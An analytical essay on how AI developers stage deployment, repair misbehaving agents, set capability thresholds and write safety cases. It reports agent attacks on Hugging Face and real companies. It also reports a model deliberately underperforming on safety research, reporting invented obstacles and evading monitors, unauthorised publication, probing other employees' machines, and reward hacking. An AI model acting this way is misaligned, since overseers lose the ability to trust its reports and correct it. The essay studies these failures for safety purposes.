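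The events of 2026 support the first premise of iterative deployment better than the third. OpenAI saw signs of trouble weeks before its agents reached Hugging Face, while the damage was still limited, but staff let the work continue. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that small steps produce such early warnings, but he complains that OpenAI's redesign of its long-running model left alone the underlying tendency to put the task ahead of the rules. He argues that iteration can work if it finds the underlying problem, but that patching one symptom after another is "sitting on a time bomb". OpenAI did try to reduce the tendency through training, so his criticism is too strong as an account of what it intended. However, its published evidence is mostly about how many unwanted actions the safeguards caught, and much less about how often the model attempted them.

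Evidence on concealment is mixed. In September 2025, OpenAI said it had no evidence that its deployed models could suddenly "flip a switch" and begin harmful scheming. Many of the agents in the Hugging Face attack wrote openly about what they were doing, which a patient deceiver would not do. Newer models are harder to monitor, however. OpenAI reported that Astra, when instructed to evade its monitors, could deliberately underperform without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi notes that Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was even better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests and showed more signs of evaluation awareness. These results show that the models are able to deceive, not that they are inclined to, but they weaken the argument that developers will catch early attempts at deception.

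OpenAI's account, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, describes one failure that appeared without any such instruction. Researchers noticed that Astra did poor work on safety research, abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused itself. They built a test with matched coding tasks, and Astra met about 10% of the hidden criteria when the task was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as capability research. In most of the original sessions, the chain of thought contained no obvious decision to underperform, and the monitors raised no alarm. The problem hadn't appeared in GPT-5.6 Sol.

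Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute took this as a sign that developers don't understand their models and should back off. Marcus Williams of OpenAI had a simpler explanation: the model finds such tasks suspicious but doesn't want to refuse openly. He said there was no evidence of strategy. The published facts make his explanation more likely, since telling the model to be careful widened the gap by half. Even so, the case counts against relying on the previous stage, because a new and partly hidden failure appeared between one model and the next, and people found it through use after the monitors had missed it.

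The gap that Hsu and Arnesen measured is weaker evidence about treachery than it may seem. Their models behaved worse in tests than in real use, the opposite of what a deceiver would want its developer to see. But Bostrom's agent would behave well in both settings until it had enough power, and no coding session would give it that much. The study does show that current models change their behaviour according to what they think is going on, which is one of the abilities a treacherous turn would require.

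Outside researchers are now examining some of these premises. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let a six-person Apollo team work inside the company for four months. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the team will assess whether training gave models an incentive to subvert oversight, whether strong tests can provoke subversion, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal such attempts. If a model could plan subversion without leaving a detectable trace, a clean record in tests and internal use would be much weaker evidence that it had never tried.

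## Redesigning after a failed review

When a prototype fails its review, the developer has a list of unwanted actions but may not know what caused them. Suppose a coding agent deletes a customer's database during a test. It may have lost track of an instruction from 500 steps earlier, or its training may have rewarded it for finishing tasks by any means. It may have had a permission it didn't need, or the customer's request may have been so vague that a person would have made the same mistake. Fixing one of these causes may not fix the others.

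An agent's explanation of its failure is an unreliable guide to the cause. After its models attacked real organisations during misconfigured tests, Anthropic at first largely accepted the models' stated belief that their targets were part of a simulation. In September 2026, the company said it should not have made such strong claims. Its researchers had rerun the models from points in the original records, changing one detail at a time. Claude Opus 4.7 acted against a real company's system in about 69% of the unmodified reruns, and in 67% when the researchers added evidence that the company was real. The rate fell to 23% when a notice on the system said access was not permitted, and to zero when the operator's instructions prohibited it.

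Clearer instructions would therefore probably help with Opus 4.7. They seem less likely to help with Claude Mythos 5, which kept attacking when the researchers strengthened the signs that its target was real and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

### Five kinds of repair

| Repair | When it fits | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model | The agent tends to misbehave in many settings | The same tendency in settings that the training didn't cover |
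| Add a safeguard | A monitor or filter can recognise the action in time to stop it | The tendency, and any action the safeguard misses |
| Cut permissions | The agent can do its job without them | The tendency, and any route around the limit |
| Change what users see | Users give vague instructions or can't follow what the agent is doing | The tendency, if users stop paying attention |
| Abandon the version | The fault is widespread, or starting again is cheaper than repairing it | The cause, if the next version has the same training |

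Removing a permission is usually the quickest repair and the easiest to check. If the coding agent never needs to delete live databases, the developer should remove that permission before spending weeks training the agent to use it carefully. Retraining takes longer, and the developer has to repeat earlier tests afterwards.

Timing can also rule out the best repair. OpenAI traced its models' frequent mentions of goblins to a reward signal that favoured such words. It removed the signal and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. For that model, OpenAI instead added an instruction to its coding product. Developers could face the same constraint when a fault is dangerous rather than trivial.

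Developers can discard part of a model's training without abandoning the whole project. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic discarded three days of RL on Claude Mythos Preview in February, after the model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer and piling caveats into its answers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic went back to an earlier checkpoint and changed the training tasks. If it had kept the same tasks, the model might have learned the same habits again. Developers can also go back to an earlier version after release, as OpenAI did when an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* attributes the flattery to training on users' ratings.

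### Removing a tendency and catching its results

Retraining tries to make an agent attempt fewer harmful actions. A monitor tries to stop the attempts that remain. The number that get through is:

harmful actions = attempts × share of attempts that the safeguards miss

Suppose the coding agent attempts a harmful action 100 times a day. A monitor that catches 90% of the attempts would let ten through, and so would retraining that cuts the attempts to ten, with no monitor. But if the next model is better at avoiding detection and the monitor catches only half the attempts, the first design lets through 50 a day, while the second still lets through ten as long as the retraining works on the new model. Using both repairs would let through one a day at first, and five once the monitor caught only half. A developer that reports only how many harmful actions get through hides this difference between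 the designs.

To reduce attempts, the developer has to find out what encourages them. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both pointed to their RL environments, the practice tasks and scoring programs used in training, as a source of their models' misbehaviour. A faulty environment can encourage reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developer didn't intend. For instance, if a task can't be completed honestly, the model can earn the reward only by cheating.

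Anthropic tested this explanation by training a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, the model carried it out in 38% of runs, while none of the eight production models did, according to Anthropic's September assessment. This is good evidence that flawed training tasks can produce such behaviour. It doesn't establish that they caused either company's real incidents, because the experiment used a high concentration of flawed tasks and Anthropic found no single root cause for Mythos 5's conduct.

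Anthropic froze changes to its production RL environments for about a month in April 2026. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks, and reinstated them only after repairing them. In some cases, reviewers had dismissed the detectors' flags as false alarms and left faulty environments in training.

If developers try to repair a model by penalising it in training whenever a monitor catches it misbehaving, the model may learn to avoid detection. Anthropic says it modified its training monitor to avoid creating that incentive.

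### How OpenAI repaired its long-running model

OpenAI paused staff access to its long-running model after it took unauthorised actions that existing tests had missed. The company then retrained the model, added a new safeguard and gave users a better view of what it was doing. In one case, the model had published its work on a benchmark without permission. OpenAI reports that six later record-setting entries in the benchmark cited that work, including one from an Anthropic model. The publication seems to have harmed nobody, but pausing access couldn't undo it.

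During the pause, OpenAI built tests from the failures seen in actual use, called incident-derived evaluations. Such a test should preserve the conditions that led to the failure and vary the rest. In the publication incident, those conditions included a private instruction that conflicted with a public one, a barrier, and enough time to look for a way around it. A test that copied the original benchmark exactly might only measure whether the model had learned to behave on it.

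The coding agent's developer could tell the agent to keep its results inside the company, then place a contrary request in a project's documentation. Other versions could put the request in a bug report or an error message.

OpenAI reports that training the model to remember instructions kept it aligned for longer. This addressed one plausible cause of the failures, though a model can remember a restriction and still break it.

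When the new monitor pauses a session, it alerts the user, who can inspect the run and let it continue if the alarm was false. This is reasonable for minor alerts, but a second person should decide on serious ones, because the user wants the task finished. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt less often. A developer that does this should repeat its safety tests after each adjustment, since a monitor that raises fewer false alarms may also miss more real problems.

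When OpenAI replayed old failures to test the new safeguards, it judged every action they missed to be of low severity. It gave three examples:

- The model opened a session with fewer restrictions than its task required.
- It explored other machines assigned to its user and tried, without success, to reach some that belonged to other employees.
- It tried to shut down every process that it had permission to stop on one machine, but the command timed out.

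"Low severity" is a poor rating for the third example if it was given because of the timeout. The command might have run on another day, and on a live customer system it could have caused an outage. Reviewers should record what an action did and, separately, what it would have done if it had succeeded. The second record is more useful for deciding whether the repair is good enough.

The replay was also small, and some runs may not have repeated the old misbehaviour. Suppose a developer replays 20 old failures and the agent attempts the unwanted action in only ten. Only those ten runs test the monitor, so even if it catches every attempt, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Running each task several times would produce more attempts, though repeats of one task are weaker evidence than new tasks.

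Restoring only limited, monitored access was proportionate to this evidence. The replay would have been much weaker evidence for giving the model new tools or more users.

### When a repair fits the test

Training an agent on a known failure can stop the failure in the test without stopping it elsewhere. Anthropic encountered this problem after some of its models chose blackmail or sabotage in fictional scenarios that gave them a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of retraining Claude Sonnet 4.

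Training on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in situations that resembled the test reduced the average rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the model also explained its ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of about 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%. But training a model to behave well in dilemmas like those in the test didn't reduce misconduct on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

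Training on just three million tokens of quite different material, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice, produced the same improvement on the original test. The model trained this way also had the best overall misbehaviour score on an older version of Anthropic's alignment assessment. The original failure probably came from a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools. The advice examples also had no tools, so their success suggests that the model had learned something more general than which action to avoid in one scenario.

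But broad training material doesn't always help. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training on documents about AI behaviour had a clear effect on tests close to the training material. On tests of agents, however, models trained on aligned or misaligned documents scored about the same as a model trained on neither. The studies used different models, documents and tests, so their results don't directly contradict each other. A developer would still need to test the method on its own agent.

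Several checks make it easier to tell whether a repair has worked beyond the examples that inspired it.

The developer holds out some real incidents and keeps them from everyone working on the repair. It should hold out all the incidents that share a cause, since records of the same mistake are too alike to split between training and testing. Suppose the coding agent's failures have ten causes, and the team trains on incidents from seven. If the failure rate drops from 50% to 2% on those seven but only to 45% on the other three, the repair has mostly not carried over to causes outside the training set.

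After the team has settled on a repair, someone who hasn't seen the training material writes new tests. Held-out incidents gradually become less useful if the team keeps checking the score and choosing the version that does best, so the team needs a supply of new ones.

Anthropic has added scenarios based on the 2026 incidents to its standard tests. One gives the model a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic cautions that the newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company, took such an action in 22% of runs. A low rate therefore doesn't rule out a serious incident, and the test is more useful for finding failures than for ranking models.

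**Regression tests** repeat earlier tests to check whether a repair has broken something that used to work. They should cover usefulness as well as safety, because a repair that improves one can worsen the other. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 on tasks with a legitimate obstacle, where the model was rewarded only for accepting failure, and another version without those tasks. Employees found the second version much more usable. It did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the drop was within the normal variation between training runs, so Anthropic chose it.

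The company now considers it a mistake to have left those tasks out. In a later experiment, researchers gave a partly trained copy of Mythos 5 a wider range of such tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst, the copy averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning and the released model averaged 4.1. Small regressions are easy to dismiss because measuring them takes a lot of data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in misconduct from 2% to 3%, a developer would need about 3,800 independent runs of each version.

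The developer returns the repaired agent to its previous stage, with no new permissions, and watches for both the old failure and new ones. If the agent used to misbehave in 2% of staff runs, the developer would need about 150 runs without misbehavior to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen below 2%. Showing with the same confidence that it had fallen below 0.2% would take about 1,500 such runs.

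### Automating the search for repairs

A developer may have to try dozens of training methods before one passes these checks, so Anthropic has tested whether AI agents can do this work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten faults in small open models. The faults included deception, reward hacking, leaking private information and obeying malicious instructions hidden in a document.

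Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research and proposed a method in writing before seeing any results. It then trained the small model for about 30 minutes and submitted it to a separate evaluator. Another AI model inspected the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. The agents could see one another's results and build on them.

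Chen and colleagues scored each method by the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. They combined three to five tests for each fault with a geometric mean, which is lower than the ordinary average when results are uneven. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three tests would score 40%, compared with an ordinary average of 57%. A method that made no progress on one test would score zero. They also disqualified methods that clearly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

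Anthropic reports that the agents reduced all ten faults, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap. For every fault, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and, in almost all cases, to simulated conversations designed to provoke misconduct. When the agents optimised for only one test, the improvement didn't generalise, which further supports using varied tests in a redesign.

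Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human safety researchers, who had up to eight hours for each. The ideas covered seven of the ten faults, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. However, the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods and reported the best. If 150 equally good methods had random scoring errors with a standard deviation of three points, the highest would score about eight points too high. Chen and colleagues accept both limitations and don't treat this as a direct comparison.

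Cost is a stronger argument for the agents. Running the model costs about $4 an hour per agent, so five agents would cost about $960 for 48 hours, not counting the training of the small models. One researcher paid $150 an hour would cost $1,200 for eight hours. A developer could have agents try many methods and pay people to examine the best few.

Those people would also need to look for cheating. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%). In 26 cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In other cases, agents had imitated the tests or tried to mislead the reviewer. No flagged method became a reported result. But the monitor relied partly on the agents' written reasoning, so it might miss cheating by a model that was better at hiding its intentions.

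In a trial closer to real development, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it found a method that closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. That result covers only the ten chosen faults, and nobody tested whether the gains in these experiments would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

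Automated search also needs a fault that someone can already measure. It couldn't have repaired the failures of OpenAI's long-running model before staff noticed them, because there was no test for them. Evaluations built from incidents can supply such a test, but a failure that appears only after days of work would take far longer to study than one that agents can test for in half an hour. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that when research results are hard to judge, even honest agents could make systematic errors that neither they nor people notice, leaving the developer confident in a repair that hasn't worked.

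### Whether monitoring leaves the fault in place

Mowshowitz, who publishes as thezvi, objected in July 2026 that OpenAI's repairs left the model's underlying misalignment in place. He accepted that better memory for instructions might help somewhat, but doubted that forgetting instructions was the main problem. He argued that an employer would permanently lock out a person who kept trying to get around its controls. He thought abandoning the training run might sometimes be the right response, because further correction could teach the model to hide its misalignment.

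Mowshowitz supports monitoring as one layer of defence around a model that is plausibly aligned, and he praised OpenAI for pausing access. The disagreement is about how much the retraining achieved and how long a developer can depend on the monitor.

OpenAI can answer that it retrained the model as well as monitoring it. In August, OpenAI said it was strengthening monitoring, alignment and containment across all stages of training. It also began to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, according to a statement that thezvi quotes. No developer can remove every bad tendency from a model before using it, but a monitor can limit the damage while the developer looks for the cause.

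A model and its monitor may fail together. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning had led it to treat the environment as simulated. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. The same faulty reasoning that accompanied the harmful actions had weakened a safeguard against them. Multiplying separate failure rates for the model and the monitor would therefore have made the system look safer than it was.

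Mowshowitz's objection is therefore strongest when a developer gives an agent more authority because its monitor has improved. Before doing so, the developer should count how often the repaired agent attempts harmful actions, including those the monitor stops. If that number hasn't fallen, the safety of the added authority depends on the monitor continuing to catch the attempts as the agent becomes more capable.

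## Deciding whether an agent may advance

A repaired agent that does well on its tests still needs the developer's permission to leave its current stage, which the developer grants or refuses at a gate. A gate is useful only if the developer would refuse some agents, and that depends largely on what it wrote down before seeing the results.

### Criteria written before the results

For each gate, the developer should record which version of the agent is being judged, what new access that version would gain, which tests it must take and what result it needs on each. The developer should also set a rule for missing evidence. The safest rule is to keep the agent at its current stage, since otherwise a team could pass the gate by never running the hardest test.

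A team that chooses its criteria after testing can usually find some that its agent meets. Suppose an unsafe agent has a 20% chance of passing each of five independent tests. Its chance of advancing is 20% if the team chooses one test in advance, but 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, if the team picks the test with the best result afterward.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, staff set "indicative thresholds" for automated capability tests before running them. The company's Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can conclude that a model has reached a dangerous level of ability, conclude that it hasn't, or ask for deeper work, such as testing by human experts. The group uses the scores as evidence but isn't bound by them. This is reasonable because a test may be faulty, but it also leaves room for leniency. OpenAI treats any single measurement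 as a lower bound on what a model can do. If a model might be underperforming on purpose, the company plans to find a way around this or assume a high estimate of its true ability.

The framework is less exact about safeguards. OpenAI lists the ways a deployment could lead to severe harm, matches safeguards to each, and chooses a measure of how well each safeguard must work. The advisory group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a phrase the framework doesn't quantify. The group can recommend deployment, request more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and suggest narrower conditions or stronger protection. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch objected in 2025 that the framework didn't specify a level of assurance and so wasn't much of a commitment. The objection is fair, because two reviewers could look at the same test result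 and reach opposite decisions without either breaking a rule.

The hypothetical company's coding agent is at the end of the staff-use stage, in which employees approve every merge, deletion and message. The next stage would open the agent to 1% of customers.

| Result after 100,000 staff tasks | Decision |
|---|---|
| No serious unwanted action; staff refuse at least 95% of planted bad requests; engineers undo every merge in the drill within ten minutes | Advance |
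| The same, except that engineers can't reliably restore deleted files | Advance with limits: the agent loses the power to delete |
| A serious unwanted action, or staff refuse fewer than 95% of planted requests | Redesign, then repeat the stage |
| The same kind of serious action returns after three redesigns | Stop, and abandon this version |

A team under pressure will find advancing with limits the easiest outcome to misuse. The limit has to prevent the failure, as taking away the agent's ability to delete does here. Admitting half as many customers would only halve the number of people exposed to the failure. The company also needs the table's last row, because a team that can redesign and retest forever may eventually pass by luck.

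### Capability thresholds

These exit conditions concern how well the agent behaves. A developer also has to consider how much damage the agent could do if it behaved badly, and uses capability thresholds for this. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which stronger safeguards become compulsory.

OpenAI sets two capability levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A Critical model could create a threat with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a model is High if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It is Critical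 if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new form of attack on well-protected targets given only a goal.

A High model needs adequate safeguards before deployment and suitable security while OpenAI develops it. A Critical model also needs safeguards against severe harm during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The reasoning is that outsiders can't misuse a model they can't reach, but a Critical model might cause a catastrophe from inside the company.

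The July break-in at Hugging Face showed that this line may be in the wrong place. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models its agents were using, High rather than Critical. The damage fell far short of the framework's definition of severe harm, so the rating may have been right. But a developer that waits for a Critical rating before protecting outsiders during tests will act too late to prevent incidents of that size.

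Anthropic judges its models against named thresholds under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it rewrote in February 2026. CB-1 covers significant help with known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, Anthropic concluded that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Reviewers at a gate can use this split rating to identify which safeguards need evidence now. Anthropic has to show that it can stop people from using Opus 5.5 to make a known weapon, and it has to reassess whether the next model could help with a novel one.

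The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds called Critical Capability Levels for abilities that could raise the risk of severe harm if the company took no countermeasures. Before releasing a model that has reached a relevant level, the company reviews a safety case for it. It also sets alert thresholds at which people must start to prepare. *All the labs AI safety plans* (2025) quotes the company's statement that corporate governance bodies will review and approve a response plan once a model reaches an alert threshold.

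An alert has to come early enough for safeguards to be working before the model reaches a dangerous level. Suppose a model's score on a hacking test can rise by five points a month during training, the developer tests every two months, and new safeguards take a month to install. The score could rise by 15 points before the safeguards were working, so if the dangerous level is 80, the alert should be set at 65 or lower. The policies that METR compared typically call for evaluations during training as well as before and after deployment, which makes an early alert possible.

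A developer may relax even written safety requirements in response to competition. Under its framework, OpenAI may reduce its required safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm this rigorously and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions limit the exception, but OpenAI's safety standard could still depend on what its least careful rival does.

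### The safety case

Once a model has crossed a threshold, its developer has to explain why its safeguards are good enough. The developer can do this with a safety case, which Buhl and colleagues present as a way to justify both developing and deploying a system. A safety case has three parts: a claim that could turn out to be false; evidence, such as test results, records or other observations; and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim.

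OpenAI's framework gives examples of claims a developer might make. For malicious users, the developer might claim that the model resists attempts to obtain harmful help, that monitors would catch a misuser before the harm grew too large, or that only trustworthy people have access. If the danger is the model itself, the developer might claim that it lacks the ability to cause the harm alone, that its values or its obedience to instructions prevent it from doing so, that overseers would catch it, or that its permissions leave it no way to act. If a model crosses a threshold for autonomous hacking, it is much harder to claim that it lacks the ability, so the developer has to rely more on the other claims.

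For the next stage, the coding agent's company wants to claim that the agent is safe enough to handle 10,000 customer tasks a day for 30 days if it merges, deletes and sends messages only with the customer's approval. The company divides this claim into four smaller ones.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent rarely causes a serious unwanted action | Customers' tasks will resemble those of staff | 100,000 staff tasks without one | Customers may give vaguer instructions |
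| Approvers refuse dangerous requests | People who refuse planted requests will refuse real ones | Staff refused at least 95% of planted requests | Customers will be the approvers, and none has taken this test |
| Engineers can repair a bad merge | A mistake that lasts ten minutes does little permanent harm | Rollback drills | A rollback can't recall copied data |
| The company notices failures | Experts can find what the automatic grader missed | Experts' reading of a random sample of runs | Rare failures may not appear in the sample |

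Setting out the case this way exposes a mistake in the company's plan. It intended to test volunteer customers with planted requests during the 1% stage, when customers would already be approving real merges. The company should test the volunteers before that stage opens.

The company must also define "safe enough" in the case. After 100,000 staff tasks without a serious unwanted action, the rate of such actions could still be as high as three in 100,000, at 95% confidence. The next stage involves 300,000 customer tasks over 30 days, so the company can't rule out an average of nine serious unwanted actions in that period. If it considers that too many, it can gather more evidence or start with 1,000 customer tasks a day, which would reduce the figure to 0.9.

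A case that depends on several claims is weaker than any one of them. If reviewers are 95% sure of each of four claims, and their doubts are independent, they should be only about 81% sure that all four are true. The company can strengthen the case by arranging its safeguards so that the main claim still holds if one of the safeguards fails. For example, backups that the agent can't change or delete would protect a database even if a customer approved its deletion.

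Claims also have to be specific enough to refute. Apollo Research's assessment inside OpenAI, one of several that OpenAI describes as complementing its safety cases, meets this test. One of the four claims that thezvi lists is that OpenAI's models have not attempted subversion during internal use, which a single well-documented attempt would disprove. A claim that the models are "broadly aligned" would be consistent with almost anything the assessors found.

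### What other industries know about safety cases

Aerospace, nuclear and car engineers used safety cases long before AI developers did. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that alignment researchers' safety cases have significant limitations and that these researchers need to learn more from established safety assurance methods. Their case study covers deceptive models and AI help with weapons of mass destruction.

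The criticism matters because a team can easily write something that has the form of a safety case without the discipline behind it. A team that wants its agent to pass will tend to collect supporting evidence and stop. An engineer trained in safety assurance starts from the hazards, looks for facts that would defeat the argument, and revises the case throughout the system's life. In the coding agent's case, such facts appear mainly in the column of weak points. Without that column, the table would have looked convincing, and nobody would have noticed that customers hadn't taken the test.

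However, better methods can't make up for missing knowledge. An aircraft engineer can often calculate how a part will fail from its material and load, but nobody can yet calculate a model's tendency to deceive. Evidence about that tendency has to come mostly from tests and monitoring, which are imperfect.

The driverless-car industry already makes similar decisions regularly. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025) sets out the criteria that Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, uses to approve a new software release of its driving system. Reviewers assess the risk that would remain if that version went on the road. They consider, among other things, its performance in collision-avoidance tests, its predicted collision risk and its cybersecurity. The criteria don't depend on one vehicle design, but Waymo cautions that another company using them would also need the safety-management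 practices that support them.

Agent developers can copy Waymo's practice of judging several aspects of a release instead of relying on one overall safety score. Suppose the coding agent scores 99% on reversing merges, 98% on seeking approval and 60% on protecting secret keys. Its average is about 86%, so it would pass if the only requirement were an average of 85%. It would fail if it needed at least 95% on each, and it should fail, because being good at reversing merges doesn't reduce the harm from leaking keys.

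Waymo can compare its crashes per mile with those of human drivers on similar roads. Developers of general-purpose agents seldom have a comparable human baseline, because the agents' tasks vary so much and few companies record how often their own employees exceed their permissions. A developer can get closer to one by restricting the agent to one kind of work and first measuring how people do it.

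### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

OpenAI included several of these ideas in guidelines for reinforcement learning on its most advanced models, published on September 28, 2026. The team responsible for a training run must explain how it will train the model to behave, contain it and monitor it. Another staff member then looks for flaws in the team's argument, estimates the risk independently and writes a dissenting report, to which the team must reply. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the documents then go to senior leaders, each of whom can veto the run.

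The dissenting report is a good safeguard against a team collecting only favourable evidence. Its value depends on whether the dissenter can examine the records and object without losing anything by it. The guidelines partly meet these conditions by giving auditors enough access to check the case and by counting safety in the performance reviews of the leaders responsible for the run.

Approval under the guidelines can lapse. The company should have a plan ready to pause every affected run at once if someone finds a problem that invalidates the safety case, such as a new security flaw. A run should also stop automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within the time allowed. To find the cause of a serious incident, researchers should rerun parts of the training or of the agent's work with selected changes. The company should notify affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish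 its findings when the investigation ends.

The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines with further technical measures. Developers should store agents' records so that nobody can alter them, and they should set the level at which a model's recognition that it is being tested would block a run. The automated programs that grade a model shouldn't see its chain of thought, so that training doesn't teach it to hide its intentions. The guidelines cover only RL training, not whether a finished model may go to staff or customers.

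thezvi welcomed the guidelines but doubted that following all of them would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about cases built by listing risks, since a list can omit the one that matters. He also wants any attempt at misconduct to count as an incident, even if a safeguard prevented it or the model abandoned it for strategic reasons. OpenAI should adopt that proposal, since a count of completed harm alone would hide a rise in attempts.

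OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and says it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complex new behaviour. David Robinson, who helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, resigned and publicly demanded safeguards closer to those industries' standards. He wrote that "the time for trial and error is over" (The Business Times, *‘Time for trial and error is over’*). OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

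OpenAI is probably right that nobody can yet write a safety case of that quality for a frontier model. But that is a better reason for the extra care Robinson demands than for normal progress through the gates. When the argument for safety is weak, the developer should give the agent less authority at each step. By November, OpenAI said that it had introduced safety cases and that its new requirements slowed its releases.

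### GPT-6 Astra: release with limits

The public part of OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra took less than four weeks. On August 7, 2026, the company announced that early results were strong enough that it couldn't rule out a Critical level of hacking ability. Without waiting for certainty, it restricted the model's network and tool access, began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, and paused internal work that didn't yet meet the stricter security requirements.

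By September 1, OpenAI had decided that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can exploit known software flaws. Because the model might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently, and Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In separate work with human experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. The work with experts is strong evidence of capability because it doesn't depend on a public benchmark.

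The company then had to show that its safeguards could deal with both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model. For malicious users, its main published figure concerns jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving help it should refuse. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, so its rate of failing to refuse was about a fifth of Sol's.

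That is a large improvement, but refusals alone wouldn't stop a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the refusal, ten attempts would give about a 59% chance of at least one success. The same calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol gives over 99%. Real attempts aren't independent, however, and an answer that isn't a refusal may still be useless. OpenAI also uses classifiers to block requests and investigates suspicious accounts. The case for release needed these safeguards, and estimating the remaining risk requires knowing how much they catch.

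To test the model's own conduct, OpenAI built a simulated trap from the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The model could either work on its task or attack nearby security systems that were off limits. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to reach those systems in 56% of runs. Astra never tried, and it still solved some of the tasks legitimately. In another test, an automatic reviewer denied the model permission for an action, and Astra never tried to get around the denial.

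The announcement doesn't give the number of runs that produced the zero result. The true rate could still be as high as about 10% after 30 clean runs, or about 1% after 300. Either would be a clear improvement on 56%, but for a model with Critical ability, a release decision might depend on the difference between them.

OpenAI had found Astra harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, which counted against release because monitoring was one of the protections it relied on to catch unauthorised actions. The company answered that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break restrictions, and that it had evaded monitors mainly when testers told it to. Both points are relevant, but they aren't fully independent, because the evidence for better behaviour comes partly from monitors' flags. In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared standards under which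 developers would demonstrate safeguards before passing each capability threshold, beginning with the ability to monitor a model. Under a strict version of that rule, OpenAI would have had to resolve the decline in monitorability before releasing Astra.

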